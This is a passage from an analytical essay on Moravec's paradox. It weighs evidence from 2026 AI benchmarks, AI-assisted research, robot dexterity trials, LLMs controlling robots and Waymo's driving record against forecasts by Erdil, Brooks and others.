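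The evidence on longer tasks is closer to his expectations. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. That speed is nowhere near a thousand times an office worker's, though it is an improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, which took about 75 minutes per task and scored lower. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable models, is already not worth its price for many tasks.

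The quality of AI's work is a separate obstacle. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on Epoch's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and held it to the standards Epoch applies to people. The best models scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard expected of an employee. These results fit both Erdil's forecast and a forecast of five years, so they do little to decide between them.

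### The paradox as an argument for short timelines

The paradox can also support the opposite conclusion. If AI masters abstract work first, it may automate AI research early, and the automated researchers could then speed up progress on everything else, including robots. In his 2024 essay, Erdil himself lists the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research, among the first tasks to be automated. He also lists software engineering, because it is a new skill in evolutionary terms and there is a great deal of code to learn from.

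His list continues with novels, music, digital art and the parts of senior management that people can do remotely, although he expects companies to keep human managers for social and legal reasons. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons come later because they need dexterity. He does not count teachers and pharmacists as protected, even though they usually work in person, because their jobs don't require complex physical skills.

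Erdil doubts that early automation of AI research will cause the software-only singularity some forecasters expect, a rapid acceleration in which AI improves AI software without matching growth in chips or physical industry. He doesn't expect a researcher's job to be much easier to automate than other remote work, because it is messier than writing code and interpreting experiments. Experiments also need chips and data, which would run short if only the number of automated researchers grew. Erdil adds that most important software advances seem to work only at large scale, so a company that stopped adding chips would have trouble finding or using new ones.

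He calls these arguments "not very strong". He gives about a 10% chance that, in the next decade, algorithmic progress will speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubles. He still thinks a broader economic acceleration is plausible, but only after AI has automated much of the economy, which is too late to shorten his timeline for remote work.

Erdil's point about messiness is somewhat at odds with his 2024 list, unless AI takes over the abstract parts of research early and the rest much later. Anthropic's experience is consistent with that so far. In September 2026 the company estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal test in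 which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

The overall speed-up was much smaller than one might expect from these figures. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. Claude was already writing a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's products, so something other than writing code must limit the pace. The limit could be scarce chips, as Erdil predicted, or the time people spend checking the work.

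AI may ease the limit on chips by using them more efficiently. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems. A separate coding agent ran the experiments so that programming skill would not affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). If that carried over to a company's research, the same chips would yield more than twice as much progress. A run by the model also cost about a thirtieth as much as an average run by one of the 24 experts, which counts against Erdil's expectation that AI would start out no cheaper than people at this kind of work.

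But Sherburn gave the models their research problems, and models seem worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimated agreement among people was 77%. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026) had models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature frozen in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell well short on concrete approaches. Proposals were judged by how closely they resembled what people did next, so a good idea that nobody had thought of would count as a failure.

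## What language models and robots have shown

Mathematics is where AI's progress looks most like the paradox. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A computer had checked the proof, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) add that OpenAI did not properly credit the human work behind it. The result settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, but the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. A proof made with AI also appeared that month for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

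Physical Intelligence had seen the paradox in a much smaller feat in December 2025, when it pointed out that language models could solve gold-medal problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad but "can't write down the answer with a pencil". The 2026 proofs widen that contrast and fit the narrow version well. They also fit Narayanan's distinction between closed and open tasks, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line, which lets an AI system find out quickly which of its attempts worked.

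Ordinary conversation is a bigger problem for the broad version. Moravec counted language and common-sense reasoning among the things computers did worst, but LLMs now converse fluently and have a good deal of everyday knowledge. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes SayCan, a Google system from 2022 that used an LLM to plan a robot's chores. The LLM could work out that cleaning up a spill starts with fetching a rag, and that a placemat would be a poor substitute.

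A defender of the paradox can reply that AI handles language well because language evolved recently, or because the web contains so much of it. Either explanation may be right, but accepting either means giving up the rule that whatever is easy for people is hard for AI.

### Image recognition

Recognising what is in a picture was the first of the "easy" skills that machines learned. Brooks dates the change to 2012, when deep learning began to take over computer vision. Earlier researchers had written separate procedures for finding edges, judging shape and shading, and allowing for changes in the light. The new systems learned from large numbers of labelled images. Their early layers apply the same learned patterns across the whole picture, so a network that recognises a cat in the lower left corner also recognises it at the top.

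Narayanan counts this advance against the paradox. Brooks draws a narrower lesson from it, that learning worked because people had first put the right data into the right form. Engineers built into the network by hand the idea of repeating one pattern detector across an image, which came from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Cameras and image formats had already captured what a human eye needs to make sense of a scene.

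Naming objects is also only part of seeing. Physical Intelligence observes that current systems' perception still depends largely on captions, labels and explanations, which record what people can easily put into words. A caption will identify a wet sponge, but it probably won't mention how far the sponge compresses when someone presses it against a pan.

### Can a robot learn dexterity without touch?

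Brooks applies the same lesson to robot hands. In September 2025 he predicted that the humanoid robots then in development would not become dexterous, because companies such as Figure and Tesla were training them on video of people at work. In *Project Go-Big*, for example, Figure announced a plan to collect such video at the scale of the internet, with help from a property company that owns more than 100,000 homes. Engineers have no way to record and replay touch comparable to those they have long had for sound and images, so Brooks thinks the most important data is missing.

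He supports this with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled, dropped matches and took about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

She did eventually light the match, though, and she could still feel forces through her muscles and the rest of her hand. The experiment is good evidence that touch makes people faster and surer, but weaker evidence that a machine needs touch, since a machine could learn from the start to rely on something else. When a reader raised the case of a woman who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk, Brooks answered that her dexterity is far below what a factory job requires. He added that nobody without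 touch can reach into a bag and pick out the right object without looking.

Brooks also cited a set of 15 household tasks by Benjie Holson, a colleague at his company Robust AI, which included wiping a counter, turning a sock inside out and opening a door with a key. Holson called them the Humanoid Olympic Games and divided them into five events, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task. Brooks thought any eight-year-old could do them all. Holson chose tasks that he believed would require more than cameras and simple grippers, and he expected it to take a year or a year and a half before robots could do the hardest ones.

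Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 tasks within about three months. For each task, the company took a model it had already trained on many other robot tasks and adapted it using recordings of people controlling robots remotely. Most tasks required less than nine hours of recordings. On average, the adapted models succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task.

The company also adapted an ordinary vision-language model with no earlier robot training. The model completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress. Training on web data that shows what keys and locks look like was evidently not enough, which supports the company's view that scarce data explains the paradox.

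The robots had no force sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson explains that a camera near the fingers captures the visible effects of force. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the knife bends and the bread squashes, and the model estimates the pressure from that. Holson had expected the peanut butter and key tasks to require a sense of force, and says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with vision alone.

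These results count against Brooks on these tasks, but they don't settle his larger claim, because about half the attempts failed and none involved finding something by feel. Some of the limits were mechanical. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only by using a tool, which was against the rules.

Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, and now says at least six. But he told Scientific American that the same system might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards handling such changes seems to need ten times as much data.

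Holson then set a second round of harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, including catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail, opening a granola bar and putting on a duvet cover. Robots are allowed ten times as long as a person, which gives them 46 minutes for the duvet. He puts current robots at "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". If he is right, they have already passed the one-year-old in Moravec's famous sentence, at least in tasks that someone has trained them to do.

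### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Brooks co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. In July 2026, he wrote that no laboratory had yet shown a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. He said the homes in companies' videos were film sets with wide walkways and no people. He expects an expensive robot that can get around almost any home no earlier than 2030, and an affordable one no earlier than 2035.

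Figure published a partial answer in September. It rented 30 homes around San Francisco and tested robots there running a new model, Helix 2.5, which had no training data from those homes or the objects in them. Li Yuan's article for 新浪科技, *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), gives the results. An attempt counted as a failure if it ran over time or a person had to step in for safety.

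| Task | What counted as success | Successes in 140 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 (40%) |
| Folding towels | All four folded and in the basket | 87 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Pillows, duvet and coverage all correct | 94 (67%) |

Overall, the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, reports that an otherwise identical system succeeded in only 8% without preliminary training on Index, Figure's collection of recorded human activity. Much of the robots' success therefore depended on what the model learned from those recordings. The model still needed separate training data for each of the three chores, so Figure tested whether a robot already trained to make beds could make an unfamiliar one, not whether it could work out the task without that training.

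Brooks could fairly object that this was still not the clutter he meant. Li thought the footage looked like 30 well-lit show homes. The test is also a poor guide to whether video alone is enough, because Figure's current robot has fingertip sensors that detect forces as small as three grams. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* confirms that the previous version of the model already used touch as an input.

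Rival roboticists were harsher. Tony Zhao, who runs Sunday Robotics, pointed out that a robot with this record fails nearly half the time, and wrote that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. His own company reports 778 successes in 785 attempts at folding clothes, though each attempt involved a single garment. Nikolai Ensslen, another robotics entrepreneur, said Figure's results proved that robots trained by imitation cannot generalise at all. His standard for generalisation is oddly high, since a system that had learned nothing transferable would have done no better than the 8% control.

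Figure believes that more data will close the gap. It trained models on four amounts of Index data, each double the last, and the error in predicting the robot's next movement fell with each doubling. Results from the three smaller runs also closely predicted the result of the largest. But a smaller prediction error doesn't translate directly into finished chores, so Figure can't use these results to calculate how much data it would need to get from 56% to 99%.

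Fox reports that contributors add about 35 minutes of recorded human activity every second, or roughly 2,100 years per year. At that rate, Goldberg's 100,000-year shortage would take about 48 years to fill, and less if collection keeps speeding up. But the recordings are of people, and only some of what they contain carries over to a robot's body.

Other companies have begun trials in people's homes. Shen and Du (2026), in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, report that 100 SeeLight S1 robots entered household testing this year. One served bread and reheated chicken in under eight minutes, but that demonstration took place in a model apartment.

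Walking and running are much further along. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Moravec's Cart would have needed about 25 hours of operation to cover the same distance. In The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), the engineer Wai-keung Fung warns against reading too much into the sprint, because a track is predictable and the finish line is fixed. He writes that no robot can yet reliably handle a household's laundry from the basket to the ironing board.

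### Language models at the controls

The most surprising robot results of the past three months came from general-purpose language models. Until recently, LLMs mostly planned and left the movements to other software, as in SayCan. In 2023, Google trained an LLM further on 130,000 robot demonstrations to make RT-2, the first vision-language-action model, which controlled the movements itself. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, compares RT-2 to GPT-3, the 2020 model that showed what LLMs might become. Capable coding agents came about five years after GPT-3. The same interval would bring robots to a similar stage around 2028, though the two fields may not move at the same speed.

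OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can steer a robot arm although it is not a dedicated robot model. It uses camera images to choose its next step and specifies where the gripper should go, while conventional software works out the joint angles. One OpenAI employee had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap arm. 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes a more systematic test, in which Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20.

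Astra's other weakness is its speed. It pauses for seconds between movements. When someone had it control a walking four-legged robot, which needed 50 commands a second, the attempt lasted five seconds. Roboticists disagree about how much this matters. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that a single large model might eventually do both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted it, because such models react too slowly to sudden changes and are too big to run on the robot.

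An LLM can get around the delay by choosing among movements that the robot already knows. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, gave Astra a memory of where things were and a library of ready-made skills such as walking, picking up and opening drawers. A humanoid then cleaned a kitchen it had never seen, throwing away spoiled milk and gathering bags of coffee. The skill library handled most of what Moravec meant by mobility.

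Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested LLMs on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model had five practice attempts at a task, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. Another task required both skills in Moravec's chess example, because the model had to find a checkmate in one move and then use the robot's hand to play it.

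Every model walked the simulated robot to its goal every time, but the models did badly at housework. In 90 attempts, they got five dishes into the dishwasher rack and no laundry into the washing machine. This pattern fits the paradox closely, although cloth and dishes are also hard to simulate accurately, so real robots may not fail in quite the same way.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot-control systems by their odds of outscoring one another on shared tests. The leading system's odds of outscoring a fixed 2024 model doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September. LLMs now hold the top two places, ahead of every dedicated robot model. There was no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, but the leading system's odds on them have since risen 21-fold.

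On the hardest tasks with real robots, the best LLM finishes about one in ten. Counting failed attempts, each finished task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. A single attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $12. Playground calculates that the best system will finish nine in ten a year from now if the recent pace continues, or about a quarter at the slower two-year pace.

The faster projection is based on very little evidence. Most of the ninefold gain in the leader's odds over three months came from two models released eight days apart, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which raised the odds about fivefold. Dedicated robot models are still on the slower trend.

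What these models learned from matters for the paradox. If Astra picked up its abilities from text, images and code, that casts doubt on Physical Intelligence's argument that writing doesn't convey physical skills. Playground finds that LLMs that are better at coding are usually better at controlling robots, but the newest leading models control robots far better than their coding scores predict. It suggests that AI companies may have started training them specifically for robot use. If so, the data explanation still holds, but companies can supply the missing data faster than many roboticists expected.

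### Driving as a test at scale

Self-driving cars have the longest record of a machine using a sensorimotor skill in public. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers. The cars give more than half a million rides a week. Machines can therefore match people at seeing and steering in a busy street, contrary to a strong reading of the paradox.

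Brooks discounts the achievement because people still help the cars. He says Waymo has one crew that answers passengers' calls and another that can send a car instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light during a power outage. Gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open. He still doesn't expect a taxi service to operate without such help before 2032.

Waymo also stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. In November, California barred its cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued its city service.

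The cars in November could presumably see the patrol cars and steer around them, but they didn't understand why the police were there. That kind of understanding is closer to common sense than to motor control. Driving is also physically easier than housework in one respect, because a car has few controls and its main task is to avoid touching things. The cars' safety record is therefore weak evidence about whether a robot can learn to handle a wet plate.

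Self-driving cars may be a better guide to how long robots take to become reliable. Holson notes that Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. The same fifteen-year wait after Physical Intelligence's trial would last until the end of 2040, about nine years after the earliest date Holson now gives for home robots.
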